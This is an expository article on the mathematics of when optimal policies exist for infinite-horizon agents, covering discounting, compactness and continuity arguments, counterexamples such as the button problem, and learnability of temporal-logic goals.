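# When Optimal Policies Exist in Infinite-Horizon Agent Models

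## Agents, policies and the best achievable value

A policy is a rule for how an agent behaves, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected payoff. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how systems learn to act from rewards, usually states its goal in terms of an optimal policy, as do theoretical models of ideally rational agents. If an agent makes a finite number of choices, each from a finite list, an optimal policy always exists, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and choosing among them at random cannot beat the best one. An agent that acts for ever has infinitely many policies available, and for every policy there may be a better one. If so, no optimal policy exists, and a theorem about "the optimal agent" applies to nothing.

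### The agent model

The setting below is the general one from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016). At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example, a robot's actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a checking module. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite unless stated otherwise.

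A policy π gives, for every finite history, a probability distribution over the next action. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and random otherwise. Note that a policy is a complete plan, with an entry even for histories that will never come about. An environment μ gives the probability of the next percept for every history and action. Together they fix how likely any finite history is, by multiplication:

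π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

where aₜ is the action and eₜ the percept at step t. These probabilities for finite beginnings determine a single probability distribution over infinite histories.

A utility function u assigns a number to each infinite history, and the value of π in μ, written V(π), is the expected utility under that distribution. The usual choice of u is discounted reward,

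u = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the weights γₜ form the discount function. Leike requires the weights to be non-negative and summable, meaning that they add up to a finite number, so that bounded rewards cannot add up to infinity. The weights 1/t² qualify and the weights 1/t do not. Geometric discounting, the commonest kind, uses powers of a fixed discount factor γ below 1, and a problem with a last step is simply one whose weights are zero from some point on. Utility need not be a sum at all. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their simplicity, and replace its reward sum with a much wider class of functions of the history.

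A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the last percept makes the rest of the history irrelevant: the probability of the next percept depends only on the last one and the current action. Percepts then go by the name of states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, specifies an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, the transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. Here a policy can afford to be much simpler. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, and with S states and A actions there are just A to the power S stationary deterministic policies. (The reduction also runs the other way. Treat the whole history as the state, and any environment becomes an MDP, though one with infinitely many states.)

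In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, an agent chooses between two actions in a start state. One leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and to a bad state otherwise; the other has these probabilities reversed. Both states lead straight back to the start, and leaving the good state gives a reward of 1. Let the weights on rewards at successive steps be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A policy that picks the better action with probability x at every visit to the start has the value 0.9(0.2 + 0.6x)/0.19, which rises from about 0.95 at x = 0 to about 3.79 at x = 1. If both actions led to each state with probability 0.5, every x would give the same value, so an optimal policy need not be unique.

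### Supremum and maximum

A best choice may not exist even in a problem that involves neither time nor chance. Suppose a player may name any number below 1 and receives that amount. For any number x the player names, (1 + x)/2 is larger and still below 1, so no choice is best. The supremum of the possible payoffs is 1, the least number that no choice exceeds. A maximum is a supremum that some choice reaches.

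For a given agent, let V* be the supremum of V(π) over all policies π. A policy π is optimal if V(π) = V*. For ε > 0, it is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V* − ε.

If V* is finite, an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0. This follows from the definition of V* as the *least* number that no policy's value exceeds. Since V* − ε is smaller, some policy's value must exceed it, and that policy is ε-optimal. The argument assumes nothing about the environment or the utility function except that V* is finite. However, it doesn't show how to find the policy, and it doesn't provide a single policy that works for every ε (naming 0.99 is good enough for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 0.001). If V* is infinite, "within ε" has no meaning, and we can say only that for any given number, some policy has a higher value.

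### Three ways to lack an optimum

The phrase "there is no optimal policy" can cover three different failures, with different remedies.

A policy's value may be undefined. For example, if undiscounted rewards alternate between 1 and −1, their running total never converges. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives a more serious case, in which the agent is uncertain over a space of hypotheses that includes all computable functions. If utility is unbounded, then under some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may not be plausible, no policy has a defined expected utility. There are then no values to compare and no supremum, so it is premature to ask which policy is best.

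Even when every policy has a value, there may be none that attains the supremum. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions, 0 and 1, and no discounting. The agent is rewarded only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Waiting until step 10 yields 0.9, waiting until step 100 yields 0.99, and never taking action 1 yields 0. A random policy earns an average of such amounts, so its value is also below 1. The supremum is 1, and no policy attains it, as in the number game. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) describes a nearly identical problem and suggests that the agent pick a tiny ε at the first step, pick any ε-optimal policy, and follow it forever. The agent then forgoes at most ε of expected utility.

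The remaining failure depends on which policies are allowed. In the button example, suppose we allow only deterministic policies that behave identically at every step until the button is pressed. There are two, "press at once" and "never press", and both are worth 0 (pressing at step 1 pays 1 − 1/1), so the maximum is 0. If we also allow random policies that press with a fixed probability p at each step, their value is 1 + p ln p/(1 − p), which is about 0.74 for p = 0.1 and 0.95 for p = 0.01. This value tends to 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 it is 0, so no policy in the larger class attains the supremum of 1. Changing the class of allowed policies can therefore change both the supremum and whether any policy attains it.

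Restricting the class of policies sometimes leaves the best achievable value unchanged. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and geometric discounting, Grand-Clément proves that some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every other policy, including those that use the whole history and those that randomise. Requiring policies to be computable is a more serious restriction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, show that finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable for general semicomputable environments, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below without giving a bound on the error. Such a policy exists, but no algorithm is guaranteed to find one. With infinitely many actions or observations, policies must also be measurable, that is, regular enough for their expected utility to be defined.

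### From the start, or after every history

V(π) is the value of π at the start. Leike's definition of an optimal policy is stricter and requires the highest achievable value after every finite history, including histories that the policy would never produce. For MDPs, Grand-Clément similarly distinguishes a policy that is optimal for one distribution over starting states from a *uniformly* optimal one, which is optimal for all such distributions. In game theory, subgame perfect equilibrium also requires players to plan well even for parts of the game that they never reach.

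For exact optimality, the two notions nearly coincide, because a policy that is optimal from the start can be suboptimal only after histories of probability zero. Suppose such a policy fell short of the best achievable expected utility by d > 0 after some history of probability q > 0. Some other continuation would recover at least d/2, so switching to it after that history would raise the starting value by at least qd/2. This is impossible because the starting value is already the supremum.

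This reasoning fails for ε-optimal policies, as Leike points out. A shortfall of d after a history of probability q lowers the value at the start by only qd, so a policy can be within 0.001 of the best and still lose a whole unit of utility in a branch with probability 0.001. Discounting likewise reduces the effect of late mistakes on the value at the start. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 1 is available at every step, and a policy collects it for 100 steps and then earns nothing forever. Measured from the start, the policy loses about 0.003% of the achievable value. Leike measures value at later steps relative to the weight of the rewards still to come, and on that measure the policy loses everything from step 101 on. The meaning of a statement about ε-optimal policies therefore depends on whether its author measures the shortfall only from the start or also at later steps.

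### Convergence, compactness and the maximum theorem

The number game and the button problem both contain a sequence of ever better choices that does not converge to a good one. To say when this cannot happen, we need to define convergence for choices, which takes a little topology.

A sequence of infinite histories converges to a history h if, for every n, all but finitely many of its members match h for the first n steps. For example, the histories in which the agent waits until step n to press the button converge, as n grows, to the history in which it never presses it. The set of infinite sequences over a finite alphabet, with this notion of convergence, is called Cantor space.

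Policies converge in much the same sense. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define the distance between two deterministic policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose differently after some history, so policies that agree for longer are closer. Random policies converge when the probabilities of their actions converge at each finite history. For example, the policies "press at step n" converge to the policy "never press" as n grows.

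A space with a distance defined on it is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. The numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive form a compact space, but removing 1 makes the space non-compact, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, like all its subsequences, converges to 1. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, the space of infinite histories and the space of policies are both compact.

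A function f is continuous if f(xₙ) converges to f(x) whenever xₙ converges to x; squaring a number is an example. Wyeth and Hutter spell this out for utility functions by looking at the first n steps of a history and the highest and lowest utility that any continuation could still have (strictly, the supremum and infimum). The utility is continuous if, for every history, both bounds converge to the true utility as n grows, so that a long enough finite record determines the utility to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward is continuous because later rewards count for less and less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after step 44 carry less than 1% of the total weight. The button utility is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited without pressing, the possible utilities still range from 0 up towards 1.

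Upper semicontinuity is weaker than continuity because it lets a function jump up at a limit but not drop. If xₙ converges to x, then f(x) must be at least lim sup f(xₙ), the largest limit of any subsequence of the values f(xₙ). For example, a utility of 1 for never pressing the button and 0 for ever pressing it is upper semicontinuous. Histories in which the press comes later and later all have utility 0, and they converge to the history with no press, which has utility 1.

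By the basic existence theorem, which goes back to Weierstrass, **an upper semicontinuous function on a nonempty compact space attains its supremum.** Grand-Clément states it for general topological spaces. The proof is short when the space has a distance and the function f takes finite values. There is a sequence of points x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some point x of the space. By upper semicontinuity, f(x) is at least the supremum, and by definition it cannot be greater, so f attains its supremum at x.

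The number game shows why the theorem needs both conditions. If the player may also name 1, and doing so pays 1, the space is compact, the payoff is continuous, and naming 1 is best. If naming 1 pays nothing, the space is still compact, but there is no best choice because the payoff drops at the limit. The button problem has the same discontinuity. "Never press" is a legitimate policy and the limit of pressing later and later, but it is worth 0.

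The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the button's reward is 1 regardless of when the agent presses it, the utility still drops to 0 at the limit, but pressing at the first step is optimal.

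## Why an optimal policy exists with finite choices and discounted reward

By Weierstrass's theorem, an optimal policy exists if the space of policies is compact and value is a continuous function of the policy. Both conditions hold when there are finitely many actions and percepts, rewards are bounded and the discount weights are summable. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove this for general environments, which may be random, depend on the entire history, and contain traps the agent can never escape. Later work on general agents, such as *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), relies on their theorem.

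We can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. As Leike notes, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. For example, rewards between −5 and 5 fit this range if we divide them by 10 and add 1/2.

### The space of policies is compact

The distance between two deterministic policies can be defined as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they differ. Policies that differ at step 1 are about 0.37 apart, the largest possible distance, while those that first differ at step 10 are about 0.00005 apart.

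Lattimore and Hutter derive compactness from two properties, total boundedness and completeness. A space is totally bounded if, for every distance δ > 0, finitely many of its points suffice to have one within δ of every point. To check this for policies, fix a number n and put two policies in the same group if they agree for the first n steps, whatever the history. With two actions and two percepts, there is one history before step 1 (the empty one), and there are 4 before step 2 and 16 before step 3. A plan for three steps therefore has 21 entries, which makes 2²¹ groups, or about 2.1 million. The number grows very fast with n but is always finite. Policies in the same group are at most e^(−(n+1)) apart, so one representative from each group is enough. (Lattimore and Hutter allow any reward between 0 and 1, which would make the set of percepts infinite, but they assume that the history and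 the action determine the reward. Only finitely many histories of each length can then occur.)

The space of policies is complete, meaning that every sequence of policies whose members get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a policy. Here, "arbitrarily close" means that for every n, all policies from some point in the sequence onward agree for the first n steps. The limit assigns each finite history the action on which the members eventually agree. It is a policy because it assigns an action to every finite history, and the sequence converges to it by construction.

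The two properties imply compactness because together they guarantee that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. There are finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many policies in the sequence agree at that step. Infinitely many of those also agree at step 2, and so on. We can build a subsequence by choosing one policy from each of these successive groups, each later in the original sequence than the one before. The nth policy chosen and all later ones agree on the first n steps, so the subsequence converges to a policy by completeness.

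Random policies require a different notion of closeness. Two policies that take action 1 at the first step with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001, and are otherwise identical, differ at step 1, so the formula e^(−T) puts them 0.37 apart. The same distance separates any two policies that differ only in this probability, so an infinite sequence of distinct ones has no convergent subsequence. Grand-Clément instead uses the convergence of action probabilities described earlier, and proves compactness with Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces is compact in this sense. A policy consists of one probability distribution over actions for each finite history. With two actions, such a distribution is a number from 0 to 1, and for any finite number of actions the distributions form a compact space. The space of policies is the product of these spaces, one for each history, so it is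 compact. The same argument works for deterministic policies, for which the two notions of convergence coincide.

### Value is continuous in the policy

The idea of this step is that discounting makes the distant future nearly irrelevant. Scale the value by dividing it by the total discount weight, so that it lies between 0 and 1. If two policies π and π′ agree for the first m steps, then

|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ (γₘ₊₁ + γₘ₊₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

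The right-hand side is the share of the weight that remains after step m. During the first m steps, both policies produce every history with the same probability, so they earn the same expected reward. Afterwards, each earns between zero and that share, so their total expected rewards differ by at most that share.

For geometric discounting, the share remaining after m steps is γ^m. With γ = 0.9, two policies that agree for the first 44 steps differ in value by at most 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097. Leike calls the number of steps needed for a given accuracy the effective horizon. For an accuracy of 0.01, it is 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99.

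The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose an environment pays nothing for 44 steps and then pays 1 whenever the agent takes action 1. A policy that always takes action 1 and a policy that switches to action 0 after step 44 differ in value by exactly 0.9⁴⁴. (Without the scaling, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, and the difference is about 0.097.)

It follows that V is continuous on deterministic policies. If a sequence of policies converges to π, its members eventually agree with π for the first 44 steps, which puts their values within 0.01 of V(π). Later members agree with π for the first 100 steps, which puts their values within 0.00003. The agreement extends to any number of steps, so the values converge to V(π).

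Random policies may converge to π without ever agreeing with it. To handle this, Grand-Clément cuts off the return after H steps. The truncated value is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities. For example, suppose the only reward is 1, received at step 2 if the action differs from the one at step 1. Let p be the probability of action 1 at step 1, and let q and q′ be its probabilities at step 2 after action 1 and after action 0. The expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q′.

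Polynomials are continuous, so the truncated values of a convergent sequence of policies converge. With a discount factor of 0.9 and H = 44, truncation changes the value of any policy by less than 0.01. Once the truncated values are within 0.01 of the limit policy's truncated value, the full values are within 0.03 of its full value. A later cut-off makes this error as small as desired. The argument requires that the same cut-off work for all policies at once.

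The space of policies is therefore compact and value is continuous, so some policy attains the supremum. The proof does not identify that policy, but the tail bound shows how to find a nearly optimal one when the environment's probabilities are known. If a policy maximises expected discounted reward over the first 44 steps, its value from the start is within 0.01 of optimal, whatever it does later. Even with two actions and two percepts, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ histories of that length, so this method is impractical for a general environment.

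A policy that is optimal from the start may not meet Leike's stricter definition, because it may act suboptimally after histories it never produces. To fix this, at the first point where a history departs from anything the policy could produce, we switch to a policy that is optimal from there on, which exists by the same theorem applied to the remaining steps. If the history later departs from the new policy, we switch again in the same way. Each finite history contains finitely many departures, so these rules define a single policy that is optimal after every history.

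### Why a deterministic policy suffices

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem concerns deterministic policies only, so it remains to check that no random policy does better than the best of them.

An agent with a random policy can do all its randomising before the first step. It draws an action for every finite history, using the policy's probabilities, and the resulting list is a deterministic policy. Drawing the list and then following it gives each history the same probability as randomising at each step, because the history gets longer every step and so the agent uses each entry at most once. For example, pressing a button with probability 0.5 at each step until it is pressed is equivalent to choosing the time of the press in advance: step 1 with probability 0.5, step 2 with probability 0.25, and so on. The value of the random policy is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies,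 and an average cannot exceed the largest value.

This also explains why random policies had an advantage in the restricted version of the button problem. They are averages of policies such as "press at step 5", which that version did not allow.

The same conclusion follows from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value after a history as the average of the values of the available actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If one action has value 0.8 and the other 0.6, choosing the better one with probability x gives a value of 0.6 + 0.2x, which is largest at x = 1. As Leike points out, an optimal policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value. It may randomise between tied actions, but this doesn't increase the value.

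### An agent that does not know its environment

So far the environment has been fixed. An agent that is uncertain about its environment can assign a prior probability w(ν) to each environment ν in a finite or countable list. The Bayesian mixture of these environments is

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

The mixture ξ gives the probability of the next percept for every history and action, so it is an environment and the existence theorem applies to it directly. Leike shows that the value of a policy in ξ is the prior-weighted average of its values in the separate environments, so maximising value in ξ is the same as maximising expected value under the prior.

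Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.4 to an environment where action 1 always gives reward 1 and action 0 always gives reward 0, and probability 0.6 to one where these rewards are swapped. In the mixture, action 0 gives reward 1 at the first step with probability 0.6. If it does, it always gives reward 1 from then on, because only the second environment is consistent with that first reward. The mixture's probabilities therefore depend on the history even though those of its components do not, and the theorem still applies.

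The optimal policy is to start with action 0, keep taking it if it gives reward, and otherwise switch. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step has 0.1 of the weight, so the scaled value is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.96. An agent that knew its environment would achieve 1. Leike proves more generally that the optimal value in a mixture is at most the weighted average of the optimal values in its components, because the same policy must be used in all of them.

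### What can take the place of summable weights

The continuity proof used summability only to make the rewards after a late step negligible. Lattimore and Hutter assume this directly. Write d₁, d₂, d₃, … for the discount weights, which now need not be summable, and let

σₜ = the supremum, over all policies π, of the expected value of dₜrₜ + dₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … under π

Their Assumption 9 is that σₜ tends to 0 as t grows. They require this for the weights used at every age of the agent, because they also study agents whose discounting changes over time. By their Theorem 10, **an optimal policy exists if the sets of actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Assumption 9 holds.** The proof is the one above with σₜ in place of the remaining weight, since two policies that agree before step t differ in unscaled value by at most σₜ.

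If the weights are summable, Assumption 9 holds in every environment, because each reward is at most 1 and so the weighted rewards after step t add up to at most the remaining weight, which tends to 0. If the weights are not summable, the assumption restricts the environment. The total expected weighted reward after step t must then tend to 0 at a rate that holds for all policies. For example, suppose there is no discounting, but the interaction ends with probability 0.1 after every step, whatever the agent does. The total expected reward after step t is then at most 10 × 0.9^t, which tends to 0. This is close to geometric discounting, which Lattimore and Hutter say can be justified by a constant chance of death at each step. An undiscounted environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever violates the assumption.

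The condition needs the supremum over policies. The earlier version, *Time Consistent Discounting*, requires only that the expected remaining reward tends to 0 for each policy separately. An environment that both versions use to illustrate inconsistent planning shows that this does not guarantee an optimal policy. At each step the agent either waits or takes a single reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. Without discounting, this is the button problem shifted by one step, and no policy is optimal. With the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the best policy takes the reward at step 3, for a discounted value of about 0.61.

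Yet every deterministic policy in the undiscounted problem satisfies the 2011 condition. A policy that takes the reward at step 100 earns nothing afterwards, and a policy that always waits never earns anything. But the supremum σₜ remains 1 for all t, because at any time some policies are still waiting for a reward close to 1. The 2011 existence theorem is therefore false as stated, while Assumption 9 correctly excludes the example. The error is in the continuity proof, which bounds the difference in value between two nearby policies by their remaining rewards. The remaining reward vanishes for a fixed policy, but a sequence approaching "always wait" consists of different policies, each with its reward still to come.

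Lattimore and Hutter remark that without Assumption 9, even ε-optimal policies need not exist. This is true when the achievable value is infinite, as in the environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the waiting problem, the supremum of the achievable value is finite, so ε-optimal policies exist.

### Which assumptions are necessary

Assumption 9 is sufficient for an optimal policy but not necessary. The undiscounted button that gives a reward of 1 no matter when it is pressed has an optimal policy, even though it violates the assumption because σₜ never falls below 1. Pressing with a fixed probability p at each step is worth 1 if p > 0 and 0 if p = 0. Value is therefore discontinuous at p = 0, but every policy with p > 0 is optimal. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that in the undiscounted MDPs it covers, such discontinuities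 occur only at the boundary of the space of policies, where some action has probability 0. If rewards are non-negative, value is continuous at the optimal policies.

Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument to extend the existence result to every continuous utility function, including those that aren't sums of rewards. One example is the largest discounted reward that the agent ever receives, max(γ^t rₜ). After n steps, the rest of the history can change this utility by at most γ^(n+1). For any continuous utility, the effect of everything after step n shrinks to 0 at a common rate for all histories, because the space of histories is compact. This replaces the tail bound. Discontinuous utilities, such as the button utility, need separate treatment.

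Bounded rewards simplify the proof but aren't necessary. If the reward at step t can be as large as t, geometric discounting still makes the total discounted reward from later steps shrink to zero as t grows, so the proof still works. But some limit on growth is needed, because rewards that grow fast enough can cancel the discount. Suppose pressing a button for the first time at step t gives a reward of (1 − 1/t)/0.9^(t−1), and the weight on that step is 0.9^(t−1). The discounted value is then 1 − 1/t, which increases with t, so again there is no best time to press.

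Discounting also does not guarantee an optimal policy when there are infinitely many actions. Let the first action be any positive whole number n, with a reward of 1 − 1/n and nothing afterwards. No choice is best, because a larger n always earns more. Value is still continuous, since the tail bound does not depend on the number of actions, but the set of policies is not compact, because any two of the policies "choose 1", "choose 2", "choose 3" and so on are 0.37 apart. Leike suggests that compact sets of actions and percepts might replace finite ones.

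An optimal policy still exists with a countably infinite set of percepts, as long as the set of actions is finite. There are then infinitely many histories before step 2, so the total boundedness argument no longer gives a finite number of groups, but Tychonoff's theorem still applies because it holds for any number of histories. The truncated value becomes an infinite sum, but it remains continuous in the action probabilities because, for any given policy, all but an arbitrarily small part of the probability falls on finitely many histories.

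## Goals that depend on the whole infinite future

Some goals set no time limit, such as eventually pressing a button, never spilling a chemical, or always returning to a charger again after leaving it. No fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has succeeded. The utility functions of such goals are discontinuous, so the existence proof for discounted reward does not cover them. Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the form of the goal and on the environment.

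### Where the button utility drops

The standard example is the button problem, which Mennen describes in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* and Wyeth and Hutter restate in their Example 15. Pressing the button for the first time at step n gives utility 1 − 1/n, never pressing it gives 0, and no policy attains the supremum of 1. An agent that always picks the action with the highest supremum of achievable utility never presses the button.

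This utility is continuous at every history except the one with no press. If a history contains a press at step n, its first n steps fix its utility, so the highest and lowest possible utilities are equal from then on. In the history with no press, the upper bound on utility stays at 1 forever although the true utility is 0, so upper semicontinuity also fails there.

Suppose that never pressing has utility c instead. If c = 1, then after n steps of waiting the possible utilities lie between 1 − 1/(n + 1) and 1. Both bounds converge to 1, so the utility is continuous, and never pressing is optimal. If c = 2, the utility jumps up at the limit, so it is upper semicontinuous but not continuous, and never pressing is still optimal. If c is below 1, there is no optimal policy, because pressing late enough is better than never pressing, and pressing one step later is better still.

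The case c = 2 shows that an optimal policy can exist without continuity. One can also exist without upper semicontinuity, as with the button that gives a utility of 1 no matter when the agent presses it. A drop can remove the optimum only if the policies leading up to the drop are better than all the alternatives. The environment can also prevent a drop from removing the optimum. If the original button stops working after step 10, the best policy is to press it at step 10, for a utility of 0.9.

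### "Never" and "eventually"

Let X be an event that occurs at a definite step, such as a spill. The goal "X never happens" has utility 1 if X never occurs and 0 otherwise, while "X happens eventually" has the opposite utilities. A policy's value is then its probability of achieving the goal. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only for "X never happens".

The histories without X form a closed set, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of them also lacks X. Suppose histories without X converge to a history h. If X occurred in h at step n, all but finitely many of them would match h through step n and so would contain X, which is a contradiction. The utility of "X never happens" may therefore jump from 0 to 1 at a limit, but it cannot drop from 1 to 0.

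The same holds for the value of policies. Let Vₙ(π) be the probability that X does not occur in the first n steps under policy π. This probability is continuous in π and decreases to V(π) as n grows. Let policies π₁, π₂, … converge to π. For every n, V(πₖ) ≤ Vₙ(πₖ), and the right-hand side converges to Vₙ(π) as k grows. The upper limit of V(πₖ) is therefore at most Vₙ(π) for every n, and so at most V(π), which means that V is upper semicontinuous. **With finitely many actions and percepts, the goal "X never happens" therefore has an optimal policy in every environment.** This holds without discounting, even if the environment depends on the whole history.

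For "X happens eventually", the inequalities are reversed. The histories containing X form an open set, and the probability that X occurs within n steps increases to V(π). Value is therefore lower semicontinuous, so when a sequence of policies converges, the value of the limit policy may be lower than the limit of their values. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact space attains its minimum but not necessarily its maximum.

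Suppose an agent has one attempt at a task, and its goal is to succeed eventually. An attempt at step n succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n, so waiting from step 10 to step 100 raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, but an agent that never tries cannot succeed. The supremum of the probability of success is 1, and no policy attains it. The values are the same as in the button problem, but here the utility is always 0 or 1 and the advantage of waiting comes from the environment. If the goal were never to fail, the agent could achieve it with certainty by never trying. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022), a set of workshop slides, presents a similar problem as a dilemma for Odysseus, who must sail through a dangerous strait. Waiting for the i-th opportunity reduces the risk of disaster to 2^(−i).

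The one-attempt problem, written as an MDP, has infinitely many states because the chance of success depends on the step number. In a finite MDP, "X happens eventually" always has an optimal policy. To prove this, give a reward of 1 the first time X occurs and 0 otherwise. For every discount factor below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them, σ, is optimal for a sequence of discount factors tending to 1. Along this sequence, the discounted value of any policy tends to its probability of ever reaching X. No policy has a higher discounted value than σ at any point in the sequence, so none has a higher probability of reaching X.

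The guarantee for "never" depends on having finitely many actions. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs*, a 2020 paper, notes that with infinitely many actions, there may be no policy that minimises the probability of reaching a state. A policy that maximises that probability may not exist even if every state has finitely many actions.

### Goals that no finite history settles

A single occurrence of X settles whether X happens eventually, but no finite history settles whether X happens infinitely often, because X may always stop or start again later. If utility is 1 when X happens infinitely often and 0 otherwise, both values remain possible after any finite history, so the utility function is discontinuous at every infinite history.

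Wyeth and Hutter say that optimal policies for bringing about tail events, which are events that do not depend on any finite part of the history, are "commonly undefined". They refer to the button problem, but its utility does not strictly depend on tail events, because one press determines it. A true tail event can cause the same problem. Suppose that success in the one-attempt problem starts a machine that makes X happen at every later step, and that X never happens otherwise. Then X happens infinitely often exactly when the attempt succeeds, so no policy is optimal for making X happen infinitely often.

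In finite MDPs, optimal policies always exist for goals such as making X happen infinitely often. An agent that acts for ever will, with probability 1, eventually remain in an *end component*, a set of states and actions within which it can stay for ever and travel from any state to any other. If X happens in one of these states, the agent can return there infinitely often with probability 1, for example by choosing at random among the actions that keep it inside. So it only has to maximise the probability of reaching an end component that contains such a state. That is an "eventually" goal in a finite MDP, so an optimal policy exists.

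*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reduction for the larger class of parity objectives. Each state has a number, called its colour, and the agent achieves the goal if the highest colour it sees infinitely often is even. With only colours 1 and 2, the agent must visit states of colour 2 infinitely often. If colour 3 is added, it must also visit states of colour 3 only finitely often.

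With countably many states, these goals may have no optimal policy. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) notes that the supremum of the success probabilities can be 1 even though no policy succeeds with probability 1. The paper also gives an example in which an optimal policy exists but needs unlimited memory. In each round, the agent climbs a ladder of colour 1 as far as it likes and then steps off to a state of colour 2. The higher it climbed, the less likely it is to pass through a state of colour 3 on the way back to the bottom.

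Suppose the agent's risk of visiting colour 3 is 2^(−i) when it steps off at rung i. If it climbs to rung i in round i, its expected number of visits to colour 3 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With probability 1, it therefore makes only finitely many such visits and achieves the goal. A policy with finite memory cannot count rounds indefinitely, so its risk per round never falls below some positive number. It either keeps returning to colour 3 or stays on the ladder for ever, so it succeeds with probability 0.

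According to *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019), if a countable MDP has an optimal policy for the plain "infinitely often" goal, it has one that is stationary and deterministic. If it has no optimal policy, ε-optimal policies still exist but may need infinite memory. In one of the paper's examples, every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0. Remembering only the step number is not always enough either.

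An optimal policy can exist even when there are infinitely many states. When the goal is to visit a set of states infinitely often, certain conditions guarantee an optimal stationary policy, such as limits on how long the process takes to reach the states it will keep revisiting.

### Learning such goals from samples

Even when an optimal policy exists, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent will learn a good one. To express goals that have no time limit, researchers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually", "until" and "at the next step". In LTL, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart becomes "the pole is always up", and driving a car up a hill becomes "the car eventually reaches the goal".

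A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ for any ε and δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether the goal is met. For example, "no spill in the first 100 steps" is PAC-learnable, but "no spill ever" is not.

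Their proof uses two environments that the agent cannot easily tell apart. In the starting state, one action leads to the target with probability p, the other leads to a permanent dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ in which action is which. An agent that sees only uneventful steps can do no better than guess, and N samples are all uneventful with probability (1 − p)^N. This gives the lower bound

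N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs about 1,600 samples if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. Since the agent does not know p, no number of samples is enough for a guarantee. Yang and colleagues also ran several published LTL algorithms with different values of p, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grew steeply as p fell.

Discounting avoids the problem by making rare transitions unimportant. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and p = 0.001. Always taking the right action then has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.01, so a wrong guess loses at most that much. Without discounting, always taking the wrong action loses the full reward of 1, because it never reaches the target and always taking the right action would reach it with probability 1.

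Both environments are finite MDPs with optimal stationary policies, so the obstacle to learning is not the lack of an optimal policy. A small error in a learner's estimated probabilities should have little effect on a policy's value. But a spill with probability 0 at every step never happens, while one with probability 0.001 at every step almost certainly happens eventually. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a "never" goal, an arbitrarily small error in the model can turn a policy with value 1 into one with value 0. It also independently proves that no PAC algorithm exists for these goals, even though an optimal policy always exists.

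Existing algorithms can learn from discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that no such reward can replace an "eventually" or "never" goal if the designer must choose it without knowing the transition probabilities. This holds even for rewards that depend on the whole history.

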